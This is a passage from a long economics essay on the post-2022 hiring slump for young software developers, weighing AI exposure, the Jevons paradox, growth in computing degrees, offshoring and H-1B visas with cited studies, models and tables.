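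AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's real effect. Or something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The data don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. Among occupations where at least 70 percent of workers have degrees, the gap between those more and less exposed to AI is much smaller than in the full sample.

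Young workers exposed to AI were also losing ground before ChatGPT. They gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The pandemic gain was gone by about November 2022, and the decline continued until they were about 17 points below where they had started. A return to normal would have stopped in late 2022, so the further decline is evidence for a new cause, though not necessarily AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the researchers work, says the declines before 2024 were probably due to factors other than AI.

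National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the ADP sample, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, and that estimate's margin of error includes zero. The discrepancy weakens the case less for software, because in professional services, information and finance taken together, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration, and some may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights responses.

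The monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate reaches only 23 to 48 young developers a month, too few to reveal much about them, but it is more informative about graduates in general. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the survey to compare unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. It found no spike among recent graduates, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed did not change that conclusion.

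This is evidence against the view that AI has already shut graduates out of work. But it is compatible with the payroll study, because a computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and takes a different one still counts as employed.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies themselves have also attributed layoffs to AI. Economists at Goldman Sachs count 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg 2026). That is about 5,000 a month across all occupations, not just programming.

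Monthly counts of layoffs attributed to AI swing too much to measure what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the reasons employers give when they announce job cuts. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total. Five months later, in October, they blamed it for only 1,265, though AI had not become less capable. A few large announcements can dominate the count. The payments company Block, for example, cut 40 percent of its workforce in AI-related layoffs in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Layoff Warning*.

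Companies have reason to exaggerate how much work AI has replaced, because investors would probably rather hear that AI has made a company efficient than that its managers hired too many people. Executives also contradict themselves. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, warned in 2025 that AI would reduce the number of employees the company needed. But when Amazon then cut 14,000 jobs, he said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", according to Fortune (2025).

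The phrase "because of AI" is also often unclear. Fortune's examples of AI-linked layoffs include thousands of customer service jobs at Salesforce, which the company gave to AI agents, and 600 jobs in Meta's own AI division. Salesforce did replace workers with AI, though not programmers, while Meta's cuts look more like an ordinary reorganisation. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm has suggested that companies may also cut jobs to free up money for AI, whether or not AI can do the work. Those jobs might come back if spending on data centres slowed.

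But the count also leaves out most of what the Stanford researchers found. It includes a job only if the company announced a layoff and named AI as the reason. A company that stops recruiting graduates adds nothing to the total, even if AI is the only reason it stopped. Goldman's own model, which is meant to include such effects, put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026, roughly twice the average monthly number of layoffs in the count.

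Job openings provide better evidence. Ronnie Walker, a Goldman economist, found that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce cut openings more sharply than others in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Walker found no such relationship between AI exposure and jobs in the economy as a whole. The result for companies suggests that AI may have reduced hiring, but the companies that talk most about AI are probably often the technology companies that over-hired in 2021, which could also explain the cuts.

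The small number of AI layoffs and the large announcements are therefore poor evidence of whether AI has replaced programmers or had little effect.

### Predictions

If AI has replaced junior work, lower interest rates should bring back senior hiring much more than junior hiring. Total developer employment could return to its old growth rate while the number of developers aged 22 to 25 stayed well below its 2022 level. Over-hiring could also explain a few years of low employment among young developers, so the number of new graduates hired each year is a better test. That number should stay low if AI is the cause.

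The gap should also keep widening as the tools improve, and so far it has. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Canaries dashboard, updated monthly, follows about 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million of the workers it tracks in November 2022. In data to April 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was shrinking by 3.8 percent a year in highly exposed occupations, according to Lichtenberg, and growing by 2 percent in the least exposed ones.

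As AI tools improve, they should affect older workers next. The dashboard's July 2026 update shows modest declines for developers in the age groups just above the youngest, and faint signs of a similar pattern in AI-exposed occupations up to age 34. Ageing can explain some of this, because the graduates companies did not hire in 2023 would now be in their mid to late twenties. It can't easily explain a decline among people in their early thirties, who were already 27 or older when ChatGPT came out. If that decline grows, the case for a structural change will be much stronger.

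The layoffs may come later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns, and that Goldman expects AI to follow the same pattern. A recession would then bring a wave of cuts that looked cyclical, but companies would not refill the jobs afterwards. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the present market of few hires and few layoffs to last another year, so this prediction may go untested for some time.

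The strongest evidence against this view would be a sustained return to hiring graduates at the old rate while AI tools kept getting better at programming.

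## The view that cheaper software will create more work for engineers

Companies might employ more engineers than before, even if AI now does much of the work they used to give junior engineers. Faster engineers make software cheaper, and people buy more software when it is cheaper. If demand grows enough, companies will need more engineers even though each program takes less time to build.

This argument is usually called the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a Victorian economist, noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, raised the possibility that cheaper code would likewise make so many custom programs worth paying for that companies would need more engineers to build them. On this view, AI could end the slump even if it caused part of it.

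Whether the paradox holds depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by one percent.

### The arithmetic of cheaper software

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out a simple model. Suppose engineers' pay is the only cost of making software, and companies compete on price. If a new tool multiplies each engineer's output by A, the price falls to 1/A of its old level. With a constant price elasticity of ε, customers then buy A^ε times as much software. Each engineer makes A times as much, so the number of engineers changes by a factor of

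A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

If a tool doubles productivity (A = 2) and ε is 0.5, customers buy 41 percent more software, but companies need 29 percent fewer engineers to make it. If ε is instead 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much software, and employment rises 41 percent.

In this model, the price of software consists entirely of engineers' pay, so everything customers spend on software goes to engineers. When the price of each program halves, employment at a given wage can rise only if customers spend more on software in total. For many products, such as salt, hardly anyone would spend more if the price halved.

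Besides engineers' labour, the price of software covers servers, sales staff, customer support, profit and the AI tools. If engineers' labour makes up half the price and nothing else gets cheaper, doubling their productivity cuts the price by only a quarter. Each result in the table is a multiple of its level before the tool arrived.

| Engineers' share of the price | Elasticity | Price | Software sold | Engineers employed |
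|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| All | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Half | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| Half | 2.41 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises by 41 percent in the second row but falls by 23 percent in the third. To keep employment steady in the third row, the elasticity would have to be about 2.4. The more productive engineers become, the higher this threshold is. If productivity increases tenfold, the price still falls only to 0.55 of its original level, and the elasticity would have to be about 3.9.

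The other costs may fall too, since AI can also answer support questions and write advertisements. But people who say demand only needs an elasticity above 1 assume customers get a price cut as large as the gain in productivity.

### Textiles, steel and cars

Demand can grow fast enough that employment rises even as each worker produces more. American textile workers became nearly thirty times as productive during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Productivity and employment also rose together for decades in steel and car making.

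The number of production workers in American broadwoven cloth mills later fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Over the same period, employment in primary steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports caused some of these losses, but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand.

Bessen's explanation is that people run out of uses for a product. When cloth was expensive, people bought a first set of clothes and little else. As it got cheaper, they bought more clothes, and then curtains. Eventually most people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further price cuts barely increased sales. The table gives Bessen's estimates of the elasticity of demand near the beginning and end of this process.

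| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough, and the decline in elasticity comes partly from his method. He assumes that the values people place on different uses follow a lognormal distribution, for which elasticity always falls as the price falls. Still, his model closely fits the long record of consumption, and a constant elasticity would not easily explain why jobs first multiplied and then disappeared.

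Whether cheaper software creates more work for engineers depends partly on how much demand is still unmet, as much of the demand for cloth was in 1810 but not in 1995. Optimists can point to the small firms, laboratories and hospital departments that run on spreadsheets because a custom program costs too much, which suggests that software is still at the early stage. But the price of writing software may be falling much faster than the price of cloth ever did. While demand is elastic, faster progress creates jobs faster, as Bessen notes, but it also uses up the unmet demand sooner. Employment in software could therefore rise and fall in years instead of generations.

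### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are the other common example. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in America grew from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers grew from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife (2015). The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent, according to ATM Marketplace.

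These numbers support the paradox less well than its supporters tend to assume. Multiplying 13/20 by 1.43 gives 0.93, so urban branches together lost about 7 percent of their tellers. Nationally, the number of tellers grew by only 5 percent in 17 years. A case study by the University of Michigan's Ford School gives a larger increase, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010. But if the two sets of figures are comparable, about two thirds of that growth came before 1985, when cash machines were still fairly scarce.

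*Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) attributes the later collapse in teller employment to mobile banking. Fortune (2026) quotes Oks's conclusion that people lose their jobs to "paradigm replacement, not task automation". The cash machine took over one task inside the branch, whereas the phone removed most reasons to visit a branch. A tool that helps engineers write code faster is like the cash machine, but an assistant that answers a manager's question directly, so that nobody has to write a program, is more like the phone.

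Oks nevertheless accepts the Jevons argument for much of what people produce, as long as people remain "complementary to the production process". Arachne's *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence* quotes the passage.

When an industry grows, the new jobs can also be in a different occupation from the one that lost work. Another Fortune (2026) article, about the economist Torsten Slok's version of the argument, notes that accounting software eliminated bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew. Something similar may have happened in software, where American employers have nearly a third fewer computer programmers than in 2022 but a tenth more developers.

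### Whether demand is growing fast enough

Economists don't know whether demand for software is elastic enough for cheaper coding to create jobs. Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve Board say in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) that the answer is unclear in advance, and *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) also treats the question as open. Crane and Soto think cheaper coding is more likely to create jobs in the long run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products.

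A direct estimate would require a reliable price for software, which is hard to get because every program is different. The next best evidence is how much software people have made, used and bought since the spread in early 2025 of coding agents, which can write and test programs over many steps.

People are making a lot more software. In the first quarter of 2026, developers uploaded code to public projects on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing it, 80 percent more often than a year earlier. Uploads had previously grown by an average of 15 percent a year, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026). The number of new public projects on the site also rose by 67 percent over a year.

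But people do not seem to be using more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that developers released about 100,000 new iPhone apps in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. Yet the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months was roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat.

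This result counts against the Jevons argument, though the argument was probably already weakest for consumer apps. Many apps are free, so cheaper production can't lower their price, and people have only so many hours to spend on their phones. The study also leaves out software that companies buy or build for internal use, where I expect most of the unmet demand is.

Packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent of American software investment between 2022 and 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent, according to Malo and colleagues. This is evidence against a broad switch from buying software to building it. Because these figures are shares of the total, they can't show whether companies want much more software overall.

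Evidence from the wider economy is more encouraging. Johnston and Makridis (2026) compared local industries with the same industries in other states. *The Bottom Rung*, a Foundation for American Innovation essay by one of the two researchers, reports that output was about 7 percent higher and employment about 4 percent higher where AI exposure was one standard deviation higher. We would expect this if AI made workers more productive and demand were elastic. But the study covers every kind of exposed work, and software could be different. The essay also expresses growing doubts about whether young workers are sharing in the gains.

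Supporters can also cite the rise in software job postings since mid-2025, as Indeed's chief economist did in Burleigh (2026), *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI...*.

Early studies of companies can't settle the matter. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) found that firms hired fewer technical workers in the year after adopting an AI coding assistant, but they describe this as an initial adjustment, not the long-run effect. They also warn that a firm can grow by taking customers from its competitors, so extra hiring at one company would not prove that the whole market had grown.

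### When agents do the whole task

The biggest objection to the Jevons argument is that demand for software may stop creating demand for engineers. The formula above assumes that engineers still make the software. Bessen acknowledged in 2019 that if machines completely replaced people in an occupation, demand would no longer create jobs in it. At the time this seemed a remote possibility. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator was the only one whose disappearance by 2010 Bessen could attribute largely to automation.

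It is no longer so remote for software. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest task an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For GPT-4, the limit was four minutes. For a model released in April 2026, it was 17.4 hours, or about two working days, though Malo and colleagues note that METR's tests are reliable only up to 16 hours. The limit has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At an 80 percent success rate, the April model's limit was much shorter, at 3.1 hours. Companies have released stronger models since then.

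If an agent can do a two-day task by itself, a customer who wants another program may not need to hire anyone. In the second row of the first table, demand is elastic enough to raise employment by 41 percent. That whole gain would disappear if agents, or customers using them, made more than 29 percent of all software without an engineer.

Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, predicts more software and fewer developers. Schmidt thinks companies are short of good ideas, not developers, and that restaurant owners, coaches and teachers will build much of the new software themselves. But restaurant owners would never have hired a developer, so their programs neither create nor destroy engineering jobs. Engineers lose work only when customers build something they would otherwise have paid an engineer to make.

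Some customers have started to build software instead of buying it. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, which Malo and colleagues cite, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because coding agents let it make the same thing itself. But the organisation's own engineers may be doing the building, in which case the work has only moved from one employer to another.

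Agents can also write an enormous amount of code and still leave a lot of work unfinished. In autumn 2026 an open-source project called Craft set out to recreate Photoshop, Word, Excel and nine other commercial programs, mostly with AI. It had 2.6 million lines of code after 12 days. According to the project's own plans, the typical program was only 50 percent ready for real work.

### The last ten percent

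Supporters of the Jevons argument reply that the work agents can't do will become the bottleneck, and engineers will shift to it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent".

Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains when cheaper software might create more work for engineers. In many jobs, one badly done step can spoil the whole result. An engineer who no longer writes routine code can spend more time deciding what a program should do and checking that it is safe, which makes the finished program more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that workers' income can rise under partial automation for this reason.

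The reply still holds only if demand is elastic, as Gans recognises. If engineers do only a tenth of the work on each program, each can finish ten times as many programs, so A = 10 in the earlier formula. Employment then rises to 3.2 times its old level if the elasticity is 1.5, but falls to 0.32 times that level if the elasticity is 0.5.

There is good evidence of the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026, and compared them with similarly active developers a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools saved 180 percent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases. People still had to review the code and get it ready for users.

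Demirer and colleagues estimate from this pattern that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and is unrelated to the price elasticity of demand. A value this far below 1 means that producing more software takes both, so even unlimited code would yield only a limited amount of finished software without more human effort.

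The bottleneck is moving as AI tools take on more of the work. The estimate of 0.25 is based on autocomplete, the oldest of these tools, which only suggests code as the developer types. Newer agents also submit finished changes for review, and they increased the number of submissions by much more than the estimate predicts. If agents also learn to review and release software reliably, engineers may not be needed for the last ten percent of the work.

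Companies might even give AI steps that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that having AI carry out a whole chain of steps can be cheaper than giving one of them to a person. An engineer who tests programs slightly better than an agent could lose that work if stopping the agent halfway costs the company more than the better test is worth.

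The remaining work might also go to someone else. If the hard part is knowing what a hospital ward needs, a nurse with a good AI agent may be more useful than an engineer. If it is judging whether a large system is safe to change, the work will probably go to senior engineers, and total employment could recover while graduates still struggled to find a first job.

Growing employment would not show that engineers were safe from full automation. With an elasticity of 1.5, the formula gives about three times as many engineers when AI does 90 percent of the work and ten times as many at 99 percent, but none at 100 percent. Demand for more software would probably run out long before employment rose tenfold. Even so, engineers could be in high demand until shortly before agents learned to do the rest of the job.

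## The view that the cause is too many graduates and jobs moved abroad

Graduates could struggle even if cheaper software creates a lot of new work, because the number of people looking for that work could grow faster. American universities now award more than twice as many computing degrees as they did in the early 2010s. Companies can also hire engineers in other countries, or bring them to the United States on work visas.

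Mind Matters (2025) argues that there are "just too many CS majors", and that students who rush into the best-paid subject lower the pay and worsen the job prospects that attracted them. This surplus should correct itself as students choose other subjects, but jobs that have moved abroad may not come back.

### Computing degrees have doubled

American colleges awarded 51,696 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in 2013–14 and 112,720 in 2022–23, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Growth continued after that, and the Computing Research Association found that 83 university units awarded a record 32,266 computer science degrees in 2025, up 12.8 percent from the year before.

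Cooper reports in *Should you still major in computer science?* that about half of recent computer science graduates become software developers. If that share has held steady, about 56,000 graduates a year now look for developer jobs, up from 26,000 a decade ago. The number of American developers grew by about 51,000 a year between May 2022 and May 2025. Employers also need to replace developers who leave, but graduates compete for all these jobs with career changers and people who studied other subjects.

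A glut of graduates can't explain the whole slump. If the only change were more graduates, companies would find beginners easier to hire and would probably employ more of them at lower pay. Instead, employment of the youngest developers fell by about a fifth and job postings fell by almost three quarters, so companies must have wanted fewer beginners.

A glut of graduates can make a fall in demand much worse for each of them. Suppose junior openings fall from 60,000 to 45,000. One in four graduates misses out if 60,000 want those jobs, and two in five miss out if 75,000 do.

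### High unemployment and high pay

The Associated Press's *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) puts unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at around 7.1 percent and attributes this partly to the huge number of students who enrolled during the coding boom.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes the most widely quoted figures by major. Its latest are for 2024, and Techstrong.it reproduces them. The last column, calculated from the first two, shows how many of every 100 people working or looking for work have a job that normally requires a degree.

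| Major | Unemployed | Underemployed | Median pay | In a graduate job, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7.0% | 19.1% | $87,000 | 75 |
| Computer engineering | 7.8% | 15.8% | $90,000 | 78 |
| Philosophy | 5.1% | 47.1% | $52,000 | 50 |
| All majors | 4.2% | 39.4% | $58,000 | 58 |

Philosophy graduates made headlines for being less likely to be unemployed than computer science graduates, but they were also far less likely to have a job that required their degree.

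These rates cover people aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree and are no longer studying. Someone without a job counts as unemployed only if they are looking for one. The New York Fed (2026) counts a working graduate as underemployed if fewer than half of the people in their occupation think the work requires a degree. A graduate who spends six months looking for a programming job therefore counts as unemployed during that time, while one who takes a job in a café counts as underemployed.

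Computing graduates have more reason than philosophy graduates to wait for a better job. Cooper points out that people who think they can get a $90,000 job may turn down worse ones, which raises unemployment but keeps underemployment low. More philosophy graduates also go on to further study, which removes them from the figures.

High median pay is weaker evidence of a healthy market than it looks, because the median covers only people who found full-time work and can rise if companies hire only the strongest graduates.

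The rates for single majors are also imprecise. They come from the American Community Survey, which is large but includes few young computer engineers. Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* gives a plausible range of 4 to 11 percent for the 2023 computer engineering rate, which was published as 7.5 percent. The increase to 7.8 percent in 2024 is therefore too small to show a real change. The evidence is better for computing majors as a group, whose unemployment rose from just under 4 percent in 2022 to just under 6 percent in 2023. Even then, 90 percent of them had jobs, a higher share than at any time in the decade before the pandemic.

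The Associated Press figure is so close to the New York Fed's that it may come from the same 2024 survey, so the match doesn't show that graduates' prospects held steady until September 2026. More recent evidence is mixed. An early analysis by Burning Glass, a labour market research group, covering graduates up to the class of 2025, found that computer science graduates' prospects had clearly worsened but were still better than those of most other majors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

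### Do graduates end up in shops and restaurants?

Two studies published in September 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI has hurt graduates. Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment in survey data. They put the rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 at 6.3 percent in summer 2022, 7.8 percent in summer 2024 and 7.3 percent in summer 2026, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). These rates are higher than the New York Fed's partly because they are for summer, when new graduates start looking for work and unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

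The other study, *Graduating Into Disruption* (2026), found substantial damage. Orr, Tucker and Warren scored each major's AI exposure from the jobs its graduates used to take and how much of that work AI could do. They then linked graduation records to earnings records, which cover people in whatever job they find. According to the Census Bureau's summary, after ChatGPT came out, graduates of the most exposed tenth of majors became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job soon after graduating, and their initial earnings fell by 13 percent.

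In *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*, Gioino (2026) reports that about half of the lost earnings came from graduates moving into different industries, mainly lower-paying ones such as retail and restaurants. Gioino gives the hypothetical example of a computer science graduate who can't find a software job and ends up "ringing up groceries". The other half came from lower earnings within the industries that hired them.

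That surely happens, but the study can't show how often, because it records the employer's industry and not the graduate's occupation. A programmer at a supermarket chain can count as a retail worker. The fall in earnings suggests that many graduates took worse jobs. Still, in 2024 fewer than one in five working computer science graduates had a job that didn't need a degree, so shop work was not the typical outcome. Orr and colleagues also found that the gaps shrank but did not close as graduates gained experience and changed jobs.

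The two studies conflict less than the headlines suggest, since a graduate who settles for shop work is still employed. Fairlie and Wu also cover every major, and computer science graduates make up nearly 5 percent of young graduates. If their unemployment rate rose by three points, the overall rate would rise by only about 0.15 points, which is too little for a national survey to detect.

Neither study can establish whether AI or a glut of graduates is to blame. Hill (2026) notes in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that earnings in the majors most exposed to AI had begun to weaken before ChatGPT, and that the Census study can't separate AI from other causes. Many of the most exposed majors are in computing, where classes were growing fast. More graduates competing for the same jobs would also lower their employment and earnings compared with other majors.

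Remote work may have hurt graduates too. Researchers at the New York Fed attribute about 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to it (Olson, 2026, *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*). They reason that employers avoid hiring beginners for remote jobs because they are hard to train from a distance. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence for this explanation. It would apply to software more than to most work, since programmers can work from almost anywhere. Olson also found that recent graduates' unemployment rate overtook the rate for all workers in early 2019, well before ChatGPT.

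### The cobweb model

Students choose a major years before they look for a job, so a field can easily end up with too many graduates. The economist Richard Freeman described this in the 1970s with a "cobweb" model of the market for new engineers. High starting pay attracts students, who graduate about four years later. By then there are too many of them, so pay falls and fewer students enrol. Four years after that, companies are short of engineers again.

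In its simplest form, the model has two equations:

pay this year = P − k × graduates this year

graduates in four years = G + b × pay this year

Here k is how much each extra graduate lowers pay, and b is how many extra students each extra dollar of pay attracts. P and G are constants. Suppose 1,000 extra graduates lower starting pay by $1,000, and an extra $1,000 of pay attracts 800 students. The market begins in balance, with 50,000 graduates a year earning $80,000. Then demand rises permanently, and companies offer those 50,000 graduates $100,000.

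| Years after the boom | Graduates | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 66,000 | $84,000 |
| 8 | 53,200 | $96,800 |
| 12 | 63,400 | $86,600 |

The market eventually settles at about 58,900 graduates earning $91,100. Each swing is 80 percent as large as the one before, because b × k is 0.8. If b × k were above 1, the swings would grow.

The number of computing graduates has risen and fallen before. According to NCES (2022), the federal education statistics agency, computing bachelor's degrees fell from about 42,000 in 1986 to 25,000 in the mid-1990s. They rose to about 59,000 in 2004, three years after the dot-com crash, and then fell to 38,000 by 2009.

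The model also fits the recent boom. Students who enrolled in autumn 2021, when programmers were in high demand, graduated in spring 2025, when software job postings were at their lowest. The main difference is that starting pay has not fallen, so a glut may lead to longer job searches instead.

Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen challenged the cobweb model in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004). They argued that students consider their likely career earnings rather than assuming that today's pay will last. On this view, changes in demand for engineers, such as those caused by shifts in research spending, can explain why engineering enrolment rises and falls without students repeatedly misjudging future pay.

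The disagreement affects how to interpret falling enrolment today. If Freeman is right, students are reacting to a bad job market and may overshoot again, leaving companies short of engineers around 2030. If Ryoo and Rosen are right, enrolment is falling because students expect demand to stay low. A student who thought the slump was temporary would have good reason to enrol now, because fewer graduates would be competing for jobs in four years.

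There is some evidence that students are reacting late to the hiring slump, and some that they are reacting quickly to AI. Hiring turned down in 2022, but Gioino notes that students did not leave computer science in visible numbers until about three years later, which looks like a delayed reaction. However, a Goldman Sachs analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks students may be adjusting faster than in the past because AI is so prominent. In a survey Gioino cites, about 42 percent of bachelor's students had reconsidered their major because of AI. But Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no sign that students were avoiding AI-exposed degrees in general, so they may be reacting to bad news about computing jobs in particular.

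### When smaller classes will graduate

In spring 2026, computing enrolment was 8.4 percent lower than a year earlier at four-year institutions and 11.2 percent lower at two-year institutions, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights*. Total undergraduate enrolment grew over the same period, according to the Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026), so students were choosing other subjects.

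The decline had already appeared in autumn 2025, when four-year enrolment fell 8.1 percent to about 606,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). (Gioino gives 3.6 percent for that autumn, which may be an earlier or broader count.) The two falls are between the same two academic years, so they should not be added.

Enrolment covers students in every year of a degree, so the date when fewer will graduate depends on which classes have shrunk. The table assumes a four-year degree with four classes of equal size.

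| Where the 8.4% fall occurred | Fall in each affected class | Graduation year |
|---|---|---|
| First-year students only | 34% | 2029 |
| First and second years | 17% | 2028 and 2029 |
| All four years | 8.4% | 2026 to 2029 |

The first two rows are probably closer to the truth, since new students can change their plans more easily than people who have nearly finished. The number of graduates would then drop noticeably in 2028 or 2029, or later for students who take more than four years. Those who decided against computing in autumn 2026 would have graduated in 2030. Until the drop, large classes will keep graduating and competing with earlier graduates who still want a first programming job.

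Even if the number of degrees fell 34 percent from the 112,720 awarded in 2022–23, the class of 2029 would earn about 75,000, nearly 50 percent more than in 2013–14.

### Why falling graduate unemployment may not mean a recovery

When smaller classes graduate, unemployment among computing graduates could fall even if companies don't hire more of them. Suppose 100,000 young computing graduates want work and 93,000 have jobs, so 7 percent are unemployed. If only 94,000 want work a few years later and 90,000 have jobs, unemployment will have dropped to 4.3 percent even though 3,000 fewer graduates are employed.

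Unemployment also falls when graduates give up on programming and take other jobs, or go back to university. Something like this may have happened to graduates in general in 2026. Their unemployment rate fell from 5.6 percent in the second quarter to 5.2 percent in the third, the lowest in more than a year, but underemployment rose from about 42 to 42.5 percent, according to Gioino and *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). In both quarters, about 55 of every 100 graduates working or looking for work had a job that required a degree, so the fall in unemployment came entirely from jobs that don't normally need one.

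The number of young developers hired each year avoids this problem. If it rises while classes are still large, companies want more beginners.

### Jobs moved abroad

Companies have an incentive to hire engineers abroad because an engineer in India or Poland usually costs much less than one in California. During the pandemic, companies also learned to manage people they never meet. Many Americans also worried about offshoring in the early 2000s.

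Hiring collapsed in India, the largest destination for offshored software work, as well as in America. India's technology industry added about 450,000 workers in the year to March 2022, 290,000 the next year and 60,000 the year after, according to Nasscom, the industry's trade association. If offshoring had caused the American slump, hiring should have boomed abroad. The slump looks more like a worldwide fall in demand for software work than a transfer of jobs from America to India.

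But Nasscom's totals hide a shift within India toward foreign companies' own offices, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2024, roughly half a million more than five years earlier. Some of these employees do work that an American company would once have done at home, though many work in finance or support, and not all of the companies are American. The increase of about 100,000 jobs a year is large compared with the growth in American developer jobs. But it has been gradual, so it could be slowing the recovery without having caused the sudden drop in 2022.

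The number of developers in the United States grew by a tenth between 2022 and 2025, so American companies have not replaced their existing engineers with workers abroad on a large scale. Offshoring could still hurt graduates if companies keep their American staff but open new junior positions in other countries. This would not appear in the official counts, which exclude jobs created abroad.

### Work visas

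The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign graduates for specialised jobs. Nearly two thirds of approvals are for computer-related work. The law limits most companies to a combined 85,000 new visas a year, but universities and some research organisations are exempt.

This limit has not changed since the mid-2000s, so it is hard to blame for a slump that began in 2022. US Citizenship and Immigration Services approved between about 119,000 and 141,000 petitions for new H-1B employment each year from 2021 to 2024, and the number never rose enough to explain what happened to graduates. (The agency's often-quoted total of about 400,000 approvals in 2024 consists mostly of renewals and other petitions for people who already have the visa.) Still, when there are fewer openings, the same number of visa holders takes up a larger share of them, which makes the competition worse for American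 graduates.

Visas seem to reduce American programmers' pay and employment somewhat in normal times. John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales (2017) modelled the boom of the 1990s and estimated that without skilled immigration, American computer scientists' pay would have been 2.6 to 5.1 percent higher in 2001, and 6 to 11 percent more Americans would have worked in the field. These effects built up over several years and are much smaller than the recent swings in hiring.

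In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for one year. The fee gives companies a strong reason to hire someone already in America, but also a reason to move the job abroad. Britta Glennon, an economist who studied earlier visa restrictions, found that American multinationals hired about 0.4 extra workers at their foreign offices for each visa they failed to get, and the most international companies hired about 0.9.

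The fee came two months after Congress restored the full tax deduction for domestic software work but not for foreign work. Both changes favour hiring in America, so their effects will be difficult to tell apart. Both also came too late to have started the rebound in software postings.

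## When the decline began and how much interest rates explain

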